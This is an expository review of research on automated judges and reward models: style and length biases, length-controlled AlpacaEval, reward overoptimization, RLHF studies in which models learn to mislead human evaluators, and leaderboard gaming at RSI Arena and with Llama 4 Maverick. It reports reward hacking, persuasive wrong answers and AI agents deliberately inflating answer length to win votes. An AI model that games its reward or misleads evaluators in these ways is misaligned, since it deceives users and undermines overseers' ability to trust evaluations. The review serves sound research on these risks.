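Each question in RM-Bench, a test first designed for reward models, has a good answer and a bad one, which often differ only in a subtle error. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the original answers were detailed and used Markdown, and that a language model rewrote each in two plainer styles, one detailed but unformatted and the other short. Pairing every version of the good answer with every version of the bad one gives nine combinations. The styles match in three, the good answer is more elaborate in another three, and the bad answer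 is more elaborate in the last three. *AdaJudge* (2026) calls accuracy on the last three "hard" accuracy. When the test came out in 2024, a leading reward model did worse than chance on these hard pairs.

Li, Miao and colleagues tested three judges on 500 of the questions in 2026, showing each combination in both orders. GPT-6 Astra chose the good answer 91.8 percent of the time when the styles matched and 90.1 percent of the time when the bad answer was more elaborate. Misleading style lowered its accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.3 to 3.2. JEV's accuracy fell far more, from 85.4 to 76.6 percent. Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent reward model, was right on 70.6 percent of the hard pairs.

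The bias has nearly disappeared in the strongest of these judges but remains substantial in the cheaper ones, which developers are most likely to use for the largest jobs. A million judgments would cost about $12,000 with GPT-6 Astra and $44 with JEV.

On RewardBench, a widely used test made of existing pairs of answers, Skywork scored 94.0 percent and GPT-6 Astra 92.5 percent. A judge that favours polish can still do well on such a test if the better answer is usually also the more polished one. On RM-Bench's chat questions, for example, JEV beat GPT-6 Astra by 10.1 points when the good answer was more elaborate, but trailed it by 9.1 points when the bad answer was more elaborate.

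Some of RewardBench's labels also come from another automated judge. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), RewardBench's creators chose pairs of models with very different scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark graded by GPT-4, and labelled the higher-scoring model's answer as the better one. They checked the rankings by hand, but some odd labels remained. One prompt asks the model to play a climber on the summit of Everest. The answer labelled better begins "As an AI, I don't have emotions", while the one labelled worse plays the part. A reward model can gain points on such items by matching the preferences of AlpacaEval's judge.

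Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested seven automated judges on answers with deliberately planted errors. For each of 2,092 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics, GPT-4o expanded the correct answer into a short explanation, then wrote a rival with one flaw, such as an invented fact or a missing qualification. The researchers also made a version of each pair with more formal wording, and another with the flawed answer padded to about twice its length. Most of the judges scored above 90 percent on most measures, so they could usually find the flaw.

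To show differences between the judges, the researchers looked at 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong. The table shows how often each judge was right about both the plain version and the altered one.

| Judge | Plain and formal | Plain and padded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.5% | 70.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | 66.4% |
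| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.9% | 10.6% |

The low scores at the bottom reflect more than bias. The researchers chose these pairs because judges had failed on them, and a judge that misses the flaw in the plain version fails in both columns. GPT-4o caught only 40.5 percent of the invented facts in this set. The difference between the columns is better evidence of the effect of padding. Llama 3.3 did well with formal wording and badly with padding, which fits its strong preference for longer answers in Soumik's test. GPT-4o also did worse with padding, although Soumik had found it almost neutral about length.

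Judges that do well on ordinary pairs of answers can fail on deliberately misleading ones. Li, Liu and colleagues also compared judges' results on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, and on an adversarial version that other researchers had built to exploit judges' biases. Averaged over three measures, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.9 points lower on the adversarial version and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 47.0 points lower.

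A judge that resists style can still fail to detect factual errors. Li, Miao and colleagues asked JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 to find false content in 200 general answers without reference material. The judges agreed with human labels only 54 to 56 percent of the time, close to chance, but their average confidence was between 91 and 96 percent. On summaries that came with the source document, they agreed with about 69 to 70 percent of the labels. The two sets differ in other ways, so the document may not explain the whole improvement. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra.

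Evaluators can save money by accepting a cheap judge's confident verdicts and sending the rest to an expensive judge. On 1,610 pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench, combining JEV and GPT-6 Astra in this way was slightly more accurate than using GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41 percent as much. Misleading style makes this method less reliable because it also causes confident mistakes. When JEV was at least 90 percent confident on RM-Bench, 1.5 percent of its verdicts were wrong if the good answer was more elaborate, compared with 7.9 percent if the bad answer was more elaborate.

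### Correcting the score for length

Developers can correct a biased judge's scores instead of looking for a fairer judge. The best-known example is the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval. In the original benchmark, a model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score is its win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers its answers.

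*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a change of prompt can easily shift a model's AlpacaEval win rate. GPT-4 Turbo wins 50 percent of the time against itself by definition. Telling it to answer with as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3 percent, and telling it to be concise lowered it to 22.9 percent.

To remove the effect of length, they fitted a formula that predicts the judge's preference between the tested model *m* and the baseline *b* on instruction *x*:

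$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \text{sigmoid}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\text{length}_m - \text{length}_b}{\text{SD}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The first part, *θ*, is each model's general quality. The second part is the effect of length. SD is the standard deviation of the length differences, and *φ* is how strongly length affects the verdicts for that model. The tanh function levels off at 1, so an extra paragraph matters less when an answer is already much longer than the other. The last part accounts for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other.

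After fitting the formula, they set the length part to zero and recalculated the win rate:

$$\text{corrected win rate} = 100 \times \text{average over } x \text{ of } \text{sigmoid}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Removing the length part estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose a model's quality is 0.4 below the baseline's, its answers are always one standard deviation longer, and *φ* is 1. If we ignore differences between instructions, the length part adds tanh(1), or 0.76, for a total of 0.36 and a win rate of 59 percent. Without the length part, the total is −0.4 and the win rate is 40 percent.

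On the real leaderboard, models with short answers gained most:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Original win rate | Corrected win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | up 5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | up 20 |
| Snorkel-Mistral (best of 16 answers) | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | down 8 |

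The correction also made the score harder to manipulate by asking for longer or shorter answers, with GPT-4 Turbo's corrected win rate ranging only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. But it created a new loophole: if a developer cut a model's bad answers down to a few characters, the formula could attribute the losses to length and estimate that the model would do well at full length. Dubois and colleagues used this trick to raise a score from 3.7 to 25.9. They then limited how much of a model's performance the formula could attribute to length, which reduced the manipulated score to 12.2.

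The paper's main evidence that the correction works is that it raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement falls slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

Arena voters also favour longer answers, and in early 2024 the arena's ranking did not yet control for style. The higher correlation therefore shows that the corrected score better predicts what voters like, but not that it better measures accuracy. Dubois and colleagues call the arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its voters may pay more attention to surface features than to facts.

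Removing the judge's preference for length brought it into closer agreement with human voters, even though they also prefer longer answers. This may be because some developers had trained their models to do well on AlpacaEval. The models that lost the most places were open ones trained with RLHF, and Dubois and colleagues suggest that these had exploited the judge's preference for length. If human voters were less impressed by the extra text, the correction would remove that distortion and improve the match. Any errors that the judge and the voters share would remain.

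### Where judges and people differ

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, question whether judges like length more than people do. They compared six automated judges with human votes on up to 5,000 Chatbot Arena questions. Their model treats a judge's score as the human score plus adjustments for features of the answer:

$$\text{judge's score} = \beta \times \text{human score} + \gamma_1 \times \text{length} + \gamma_2 \times \text{bold text} + \dots$$

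The coefficient *γ* is positive when a judge gives a feature more weight than people do, and negative when it gives less. All six judges gave length less weight than people did, with coefficients from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. They also gave less weight to creativity, as rated by another model (−0.32 to −1.27), and more to bold text (0.25 to 0.77). The result for bold text fits the preference for Markdown that Soumik found.

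A judge with a negative coefficient may still favor long answers, but less than people do. Maia Polo and colleagues also found a negative coefficient for GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's judge, which makes the higher correlation with the arena more puzzling. They suggest that the two studies' results differ because they looked at individual answers, while Dubois and colleagues compared overall model rankings.

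The instructions may explain part of the difference for some judges. The researchers told the three open-model judges to consider whether an answer was concise, but the OpenAI models also had negative coefficients without that instruction. The researchers didn't change the length of any answer, so the longer answers may also have contained something else that people valued and the judges missed. The researchers found no significant differences between judges and people on technical questions, though they had fewer of these questions.

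Automated judges may also weigh mistakes differently from people. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, analysed about 5,200 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate the answers on properties such as friendliness, clarity and the number of errors, then estimated how much each property affected the choices of people and of 32 language models. When one answer had fewer severe errors and the two were otherwise equal, people chose it 62.9 percent of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 76.2 percent. For moderate errors, the figures were 52.5 and 58.0 percent. Minor errors made almost no difference to either.

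GPT-4 Turbo's result may show that a good automated judge is more careful about accuracy than the average voter, but it may also reflect the fact that GPT-4 Turbo had labelled the errors itself. If it wrongly judged an answer to be false, it would probably both mark it as an error and vote against it. Four of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85 percent of the error labels, so most were reasonable. Among the other 31 models, the highest figure for severe errors was 65.3 percent, close to the human one.

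People were also less willing than GPT-4 Turbo to accept an answer that admitted its limits, much like the participants in *Fool Me, Fool Me*. They preferred answers that supported their own opinions and cared little whether an answer corrected a mistake in their question.

Developers can raise their models' scores if they know which properties an automated judge favors. Researchers have obtained a high score on a benchmark scored by such a judge with a fixed answer that ignored the question. Li, Zhou and colleagues tried a milder approach, telling models to write answers with the three properties that a particular judge favored most. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, this raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50 to 82 percent. When they targeted GPT-4 Turbo's own preferences and used it as the judge, the win rate rose by less than one percentage point. When two of the researchers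 judged a sample of 80 questions themselves, the win rate stayed at 50 percent.

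## Training experiments: what models learn when approval is the goal

Telling a model what its judge likes can raise its score, as happened on AlpacaEval. Training optimizes for the proxy far more strongly, because it reinforces whatever raises the score, including features of an answer that nobody has thought to check.

To study this, researchers train a model on a proxy and then test its quality with a measure not used in training. If only the proxy score rises, the model has learned to win approval without getting better. The conclusion depends heavily on what the researchers accept as true quality. Some have used a larger reward model or a panel of simulated judges, and others have used an answer key.

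### When more training makes answers worse

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, measured how far a developer can optimise for a proxy before the results get worse. Paying people to judge the output at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model's answers for a small model's score. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

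To plot these curves, they needed to know how far the language model had moved from its starting point. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely the two versions are to write the same answer:

$$\text{KL} = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P_{\text{trained}}(\text{answer})}{P_{\text{start}}(\text{answer})}$$

The average runs over answers the trained model writes. Before training, the two probabilities are equal and the divergence is 0. It grows as the trained model starts to favour answers the original would rarely write. The formulas below use its square root, *d*, as the distance.

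Gao and colleagues optimised the proxy both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the model unchanged. The model writes *n* answers to a question, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Counted from the starting model's average, the gold score *R* followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

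Here *α* reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and *β* how strongly it bends back down. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25 in the best-of-*n* formula, the gold score peaks at a distance of 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 gives about the same gold score as picking the best of 6. With reinforcement learning, the gold score returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

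The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so their scores stayed useful under more optimisation. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance.

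Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any the reward model had seen in training, which is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Independent, normally distributed errors in the reward model would only have slowed the score's rise. The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, did not raise the gold score at any given distance from that model. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn this result may depend on their settings.

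The main limitation is that the gold score came from a model trained on human choices. If people prefer polished answers, the gold model probably gives those answers higher scores, and polish then appears as improvement in the curves. The paper acknowledges that its set-up leaves out cases where people choose answers that only appear to be what they want. The curves therefore show how a small reward model drifts away from a larger one, and accuracy could start to fall well before the gold score does.

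Later work has found curves of the same shape in some newer training methods, which skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on pairs of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for length during training did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. It is less clear how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), which aims to work out rules for this, notes that Gao and colleagues found no clean one.

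### Longer answers, higher scores

The gold-score experiments don't show what a language model learns as its proxy score rises. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined one possibility, that it learns to write longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with RLHF on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contained people's choices between long answers to general questions, Stack used upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD contained replies that a language model had been instructed to make good or bad.

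Answers got longer in all three cases. To see how much of the rise in reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers of similar length and compared the scores before and after training within each group. They also ran the training again without the reward model, rewarding answers only for getting close to a target length somewhat above the model's usual one.

| Preference data | Average length in tokens, before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate after RLHF | Win rate after training on length alone |
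|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are measured against the model before RLHF, so 50 percent would mean no improvement. Rewarding length alone worked about as well as using a reward model trained on thousands of preferences. However, the judges were simulated with OpenAI's models, which Singhal and colleagues warn may themselves favour long answers.

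The model trained on length alone didn't win by padding its answers. On WebGPT its answers averaged 118 tokens. Standard RLHF added another 112 tokens per answer but raised the win rate by only two percentage points. When the researchers took the original model and picked the longest of eight answers, the average length was 141 tokens but the win rate was only 48 percent. They suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully. A moderate reward for length may therefore have led the model to add content.

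The source of the problem seems to be the reward model. On WebGPT, its scores correlated with length at 0.72, and it predicted people's choices 61.5 percent of the time. When the researchers balanced the training data so that long and short answers won equally often, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6 percent, close to chance. Another change to the training data halved the original correlation and gave an accuracy of 62.5 percent, so a reward model could learn something besides length. The models were small and the datasets fairly small by later standards, and more recent preference training doesn't always lengthen answers.

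### Style without the knowledge

A model can also acquire a convincing style by copying. In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained imitators with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly ChatGPT conversations. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowdworkers rated roughly 70 percent of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

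On tests with answer keys, however, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. These tests covered general knowledge, factual questions and programming. When asked how one machine learning algorithm improves on another, both ChatGPT and an imitation model wrote an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was completely wrong. The researchers had removed coding prompts from the human comparison because crowdworkers couldn't review them reliably, but the workers evidently also missed many factual errors in answers to the remaining prompts.

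In the study, a model trained on 6,000 factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that kind of question, which suggests that copying can transfer some knowledge. Larger starting models also did better. A small amount of training taught the models to write like ChatGPT, but closing the gap in knowledge would have taken far more data or a better starting model.

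Post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant, also gives the model a recognisable writing style. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models continue the openings of human-written texts, such as news articles and college essays. Only one model in each pair had been post-trained. Pangram, the most accurate AI detector in their tests, flagged 98.5 percent of the post-trained models' continuations as AI-written, but only 9.2 percent of the original models'. The researchers kept only continuations of similar length, so length doesn't explain the difference.

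They then found a pattern in the models' internal activity that differed between the two versions, and removed it while the post-trained model was writing. For eight of eleven models, the share of texts that Pangram flagged fell by 73 to 98 percentage points. The texts still seemed relevant and coherent, so much of the style appears separable from the ability to write sensibly on a subject. That doesn't establish whether the facts survive equally well. The experiment also doesn't show that approval caused the style, because post-training usually combines preference data with example answers already selected for polish.

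### Wrong answers that persuade people

Fooling a reward model is less serious if people can still recognise a bad answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF also makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. They gave people limited time to judge a model's work on two tasks with known answers, both before and after its training.

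In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

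The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too little human data for programming. In a pilot, their evaluators had typically written two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgments, nearly as high as the 0.63 between evaluators.

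| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers accepted as right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judged arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the questions hadn't become harder. With the second reward model, the freelancers did worse than random guessing. They used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the errors.

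Before training, the arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the student evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official ones. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but it was easier to read and the evaluator found the mistake.

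Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness, measured by the answer key or the full set of tests. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose far less than it did with training for approval. This suggests that the approval reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, has weakened the study considerably. They inspected the code and found that during training the reading model received only the beginning of each passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage at all, so they could reward arguments for sounding right but not for being accurate. When Chandna and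 colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

They then repeated the training on arena votes, giving the full passage to both a newer model, Llama 3.1, and the reward model. Reward and accuracy now rose together, with accuracy going from 49 to 72 percent. When Llama 3.1 was trained with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the test on people, so it is unknown whether the better model's remaining mistakes would have been more persuasive. In the programming setting, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of solutions, which may be why the programs were so dense.

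Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either. That is true of many chatbot users, but the missing information changes what the study shows. If a model cannot find the right answer and its judges cannot recognise it, the model can earn more reward only by becoming more persuasive. When the passage was available, giving the right answer was a better way to earn reward. The original result is therefore best read as a warning about questions beyond the abilities of both the model and its judges. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say it has already appeared in commercial systems trained on users' reactions, including OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

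A model can also become indifferent to truth, making claims regardless of how likely they are to be true. *Machine Bullshit*, a 2025 paper by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, compared a model's claims with the probability it assigned internally to their being true. The paper's index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two. It is near 1 when claims and probabilities are unrelated, and near 0 when claims either follow the probabilities or consistently contradict them, since a systematic liar is not indifferent to truth. The index rose after RLHF. A model with a high index may have useful information about its own reliability that doesn't reach the reader, much as Steyvers and colleagues found with explanations of test answers.

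### Ten AI agents and their users' votes

The most recent large experiment, RSI Arena, ran in September and October 2026. Huang and colleagues gave ten AI agents the same 30-billion-parameter starting model from NVIDIA and six days to turn it into a good assistant. The agents chose their own data and methods. Earlier studies mostly used small models and simulated judges, but in this one people asked their own questions and voted on the models' replies. The voting also included NVIDIA's own assistant version of the same model as the reference.

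In the first round of voting, 1,291 votes passed the checks. The longer answer won 72 percent of the votes that picked a winner. It won 57 percent of the time when the two answers were nearly equal in length, and 81 percent when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Human ratings still agreed fairly well with benchmark results, with a correlation of 0.73 across the ten models between ratings and average progress on 12 benchmarks. Unlike the ChatGPT imitators of 2023, all ten models made substantial progress on the benchmarks, though some of it was easy because the starting model had never learned to end its answers.

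Each agent then received the 213 to 276 contests its own model had taken part in, along with the votes, and had three more days to improve the model. Eight agents trained their models directly on the answers that people preferred. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote 76 corrected answers and trained its model on those. MiniMax M3.1 Flash didn't use the votes as training data. A second round of voting produced 1,319 valid votes.

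Huang and colleagues had no direct comparisons between the new and old sets of models, so they compared each model with NVIDIA's assistant, using style-controlled ratings. Eight of the ten narrowed the gap with the assistant, and the median gain was 28 points. The table shows six of the models, named after the agents that trained them. Benchmark progress runs from 0 for the starting model to 100 for NVIDIA's assistant.

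| Model | Median answer length (tokens) | Rating compared with NVIDIA's assistant | Change in benchmark progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 → 508 | −207 → −35 | +4 |
| Step 5 Preview | 326 → 322 | −160 → −62 | +1 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 342 → 460 | −92 → −24 | −18 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 269 → 375 | −156 → −96 | +3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 519 → 305 | +1 → +7 | +11 |
| Kimi K3 | 394 → 468 | −112 → −125 | 0 |

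The count of eight out of ten is weaker evidence than it sounds. NVIDIA's assistant joined the first round late, so its rating for that round has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 100 points either way. If that rating was too high by chance, all ten models would appear to have caught up a little in the second round. Such an error cannot explain why some models gained so much more than others.

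Those differences had little to do with benchmarks. The median change in benchmark progress was only 2 points, and changes in benchmarks and ratings had a correlation of −0.19. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so this result is compatible with no relationship or a modest one in either direction. In the published figures, changes in ratings matched changes in answer length more closely. The rank correlation between the two is about 0.6, just short of that threshold, even though the ratings already include a correction for length.

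The DeepSeek model had the largest gain, and one of two possible explanations is that it learned to win approval. Its agent added the winning answers from its contests to the training data, repeated 60 times, and rewrote the instructions the model receives before every conversation. The model's median answer grew more than eightfold and its rating rose by 172 points, but its benchmark results barely moved. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, it went from −66.2 to −64.0. The agents' records show that some of them deliberately aimed for longer answers. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and changed its model's instructions and training answers to match. Another chose between versions of its model using a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as length alone.

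The other reading is that the earlier answers were too short to be useful. Sixty-one tokens is about 45 words, and more than a fifth of the model's answers had fewer than 150 characters. That is enough for a date or a name, but only 13 percent of the questions that Huang and colleagues could classify asked for facts. More asked for analysis or an explanation, and others asked for advice. A voter who rejected a two-line reply to such a question probably gave the agent sound information. On this view, benchmark scores hardly changed because most of the benchmarks test whether a model can reach a fixed answer, and the version that gave short answers could already do that about as well.

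The DeepSeek model's gap to NVIDIA's assistant shrank by 172 points with style control and 305 without it, so the correction attributes a little under half of the uncorrected gain to length and formatting. But the correction assumes that a given relative difference in length matters equally in every contest. On the French site Compar:IA, extra length was associated with a much larger advantage among short answers than among long ones. If the same holds here, the remaining 172 points could still include an effect of length, and the 133 points removed by the correction could include real improvements in usefulness.

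The other models show that length was not the only way to gain votes. The Step model gained 98 points while its answers stayed the same length. The Astra model stayed near the top after cutting its median answer by about 40 percent, and made the most benchmark progress. Kimi K3's answers grew longer, and its rating slipped, though well within the margin of error. According to Huang and colleagues, agents also used the votes to find unfinished answers, needless refusals and repetition, all of which a developer would want to fix.

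It is also unclear how much the votes contributed, because every agent had three extra days of training and the second round had different questions. The MiniMax model gained 68 points without training on its votes, more than most of the models that trained on theirs. Its gain is the clearest warning against relying on ratings alone, because the model also lost 18 points of benchmark progress, mostly through badly formatted answers, and its score on a test of how usefully it helped with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5 out of 100.

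Nobody fact-checked the answers that people voted on. Checking a sample of the DeepSeek model's old and new answers would help show which of the two readings is right. The voters were right to prefer the longer answers if those contain more correct and relevant information without a higher share of errors. But if the extra 447 tokens are mostly repetition or made-up claims, the agent found a way to win votes without improving the answers.

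## Case reports: leaderboards and product metrics at AI companies

The AI agents in RSI Arena had three days and a few hundred contests each to learn what visitors liked. AI companies have far more data on what people like, and a lot of money depends on it. In April 2025, approval influenced which model Meta promoted on a leaderboard and which one OpenAI released. Company statements and press reports can establish that this happened, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because companies rarely explain a launch that went smoothly. They also don't show how much accuracy was lost, since neither company published a count of extra wrong answers.

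### The business of preference votes

Chatbot Arena began as a university project and became a company, LMArena, in April 2025. The company hadn't yet settled on a business model but expected AI companies to want neutral evaluations. By the end of that month, the site had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models, according to the company.

The company began selling a service called AI Evaluations that September. Customers get guaranteed delivery times, samples of the underlying feedback and detailed evaluations based on visitors' votes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that annualised revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year, had reached $30 million by December. In June 2026 the chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that it had passed $100 million. Customers pay according to how many comparisons,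 votes and prompts they use, so this income can fall quickly if they run fewer tests. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and $3.1 billion in October, when it raised another $200 million.

The main customers are the companies whose models appear in the rankings. *LMArena* (Zhang, 2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta among them. They use the site to compare their models with competitors' and to test unreleased versions under false names and pick the one people like best. In June 2025, LMArena told its visitors that their preferences had already changed how developers trained models and which models they released. The company was advertising its own influence, but the number of tests before release makes the claim plausible.

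Critics see a conflict of interest because Arena takes money from the companies it ranks. Bort (2026), in *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*, reports that competitors alleged Arena's partnerships with AI companies had helped those companies game the rankings, which Arena denies. Charging by use adds to the problem because Arena earns more when a developer tests many versions of a model, a practice its critics want it to restrict.

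When LMArena launched the service, it promised to evaluate every public model by the same method regardless of commercial interests, and to reserve a sizeable share of comparisons for public and open models. Visitors vote without knowing which model wrote each answer, so a customer cannot simply buy votes. But the promise doesn't remove the advantage customers get from learning what voters like before releasing a model.

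### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model on 5 April 2025 and advertised a Chatbot Arena rating of 1,417, which put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a note to a chart on its website, Meta disclosed that the rating belonged to a version "optimized for conversationality". People who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

Users soon noticed that the leaderboard version and the downloadable version wrote differently. The news site TechCrunch reported that the leaderboard version used a lot of emoji and gave very long-winded answers. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd, below models many months older, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

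A Meta spokesperson said the company experimented with many custom versions, and that this one was optimised for chat and also did well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on benchmark questions. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) on his blog, LMArena blamed Meta for not making it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and changed its rules. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results were "fudged a little bit".

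LMArena's early analysis found that style and tone were important in the votes. At the time, its style control adjusted for length and Markdown, and this moved the experimental version only from second to fifth place, which leaves most of the gap to 32nd place unexplained. Emoji and a cheerful tone may account for part of it, since the model also fell when Arena later controlled for those. The experimental version might also have been better at conversation in ways that voters were right to value.

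Meta made a version of its model that appealed to voters and used that version's rating to promote a product that didn't include it. The rating would have misled customers even if the votes had been perfectly accurate, because it was for a different model.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Later that month, researchers from Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere published an audit of the leaderboard, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025). They analysed about two million contests and found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model, then publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 in the months before it released Llama 4. Cohere had an interest in the outcome because its own models compete on the leaderboard, though that doesn't make the counts wrong.

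One effect of choosing the version with the highest rating is that its rating is likely to be inflated by chance. Suppose a developer submits 27 versions that voters like equally, and chance errors in their ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and new votes after the release will correct the error.

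Now suppose the versions also differ in how much voters really like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The best rating will then be about 45 points above the average. Roughly 9 of those points are luck, which new votes will remove, and 36 are real appeal. The developer has found a version that people prefer, perhaps because it is more helpful, or perhaps because it uses more emoji.

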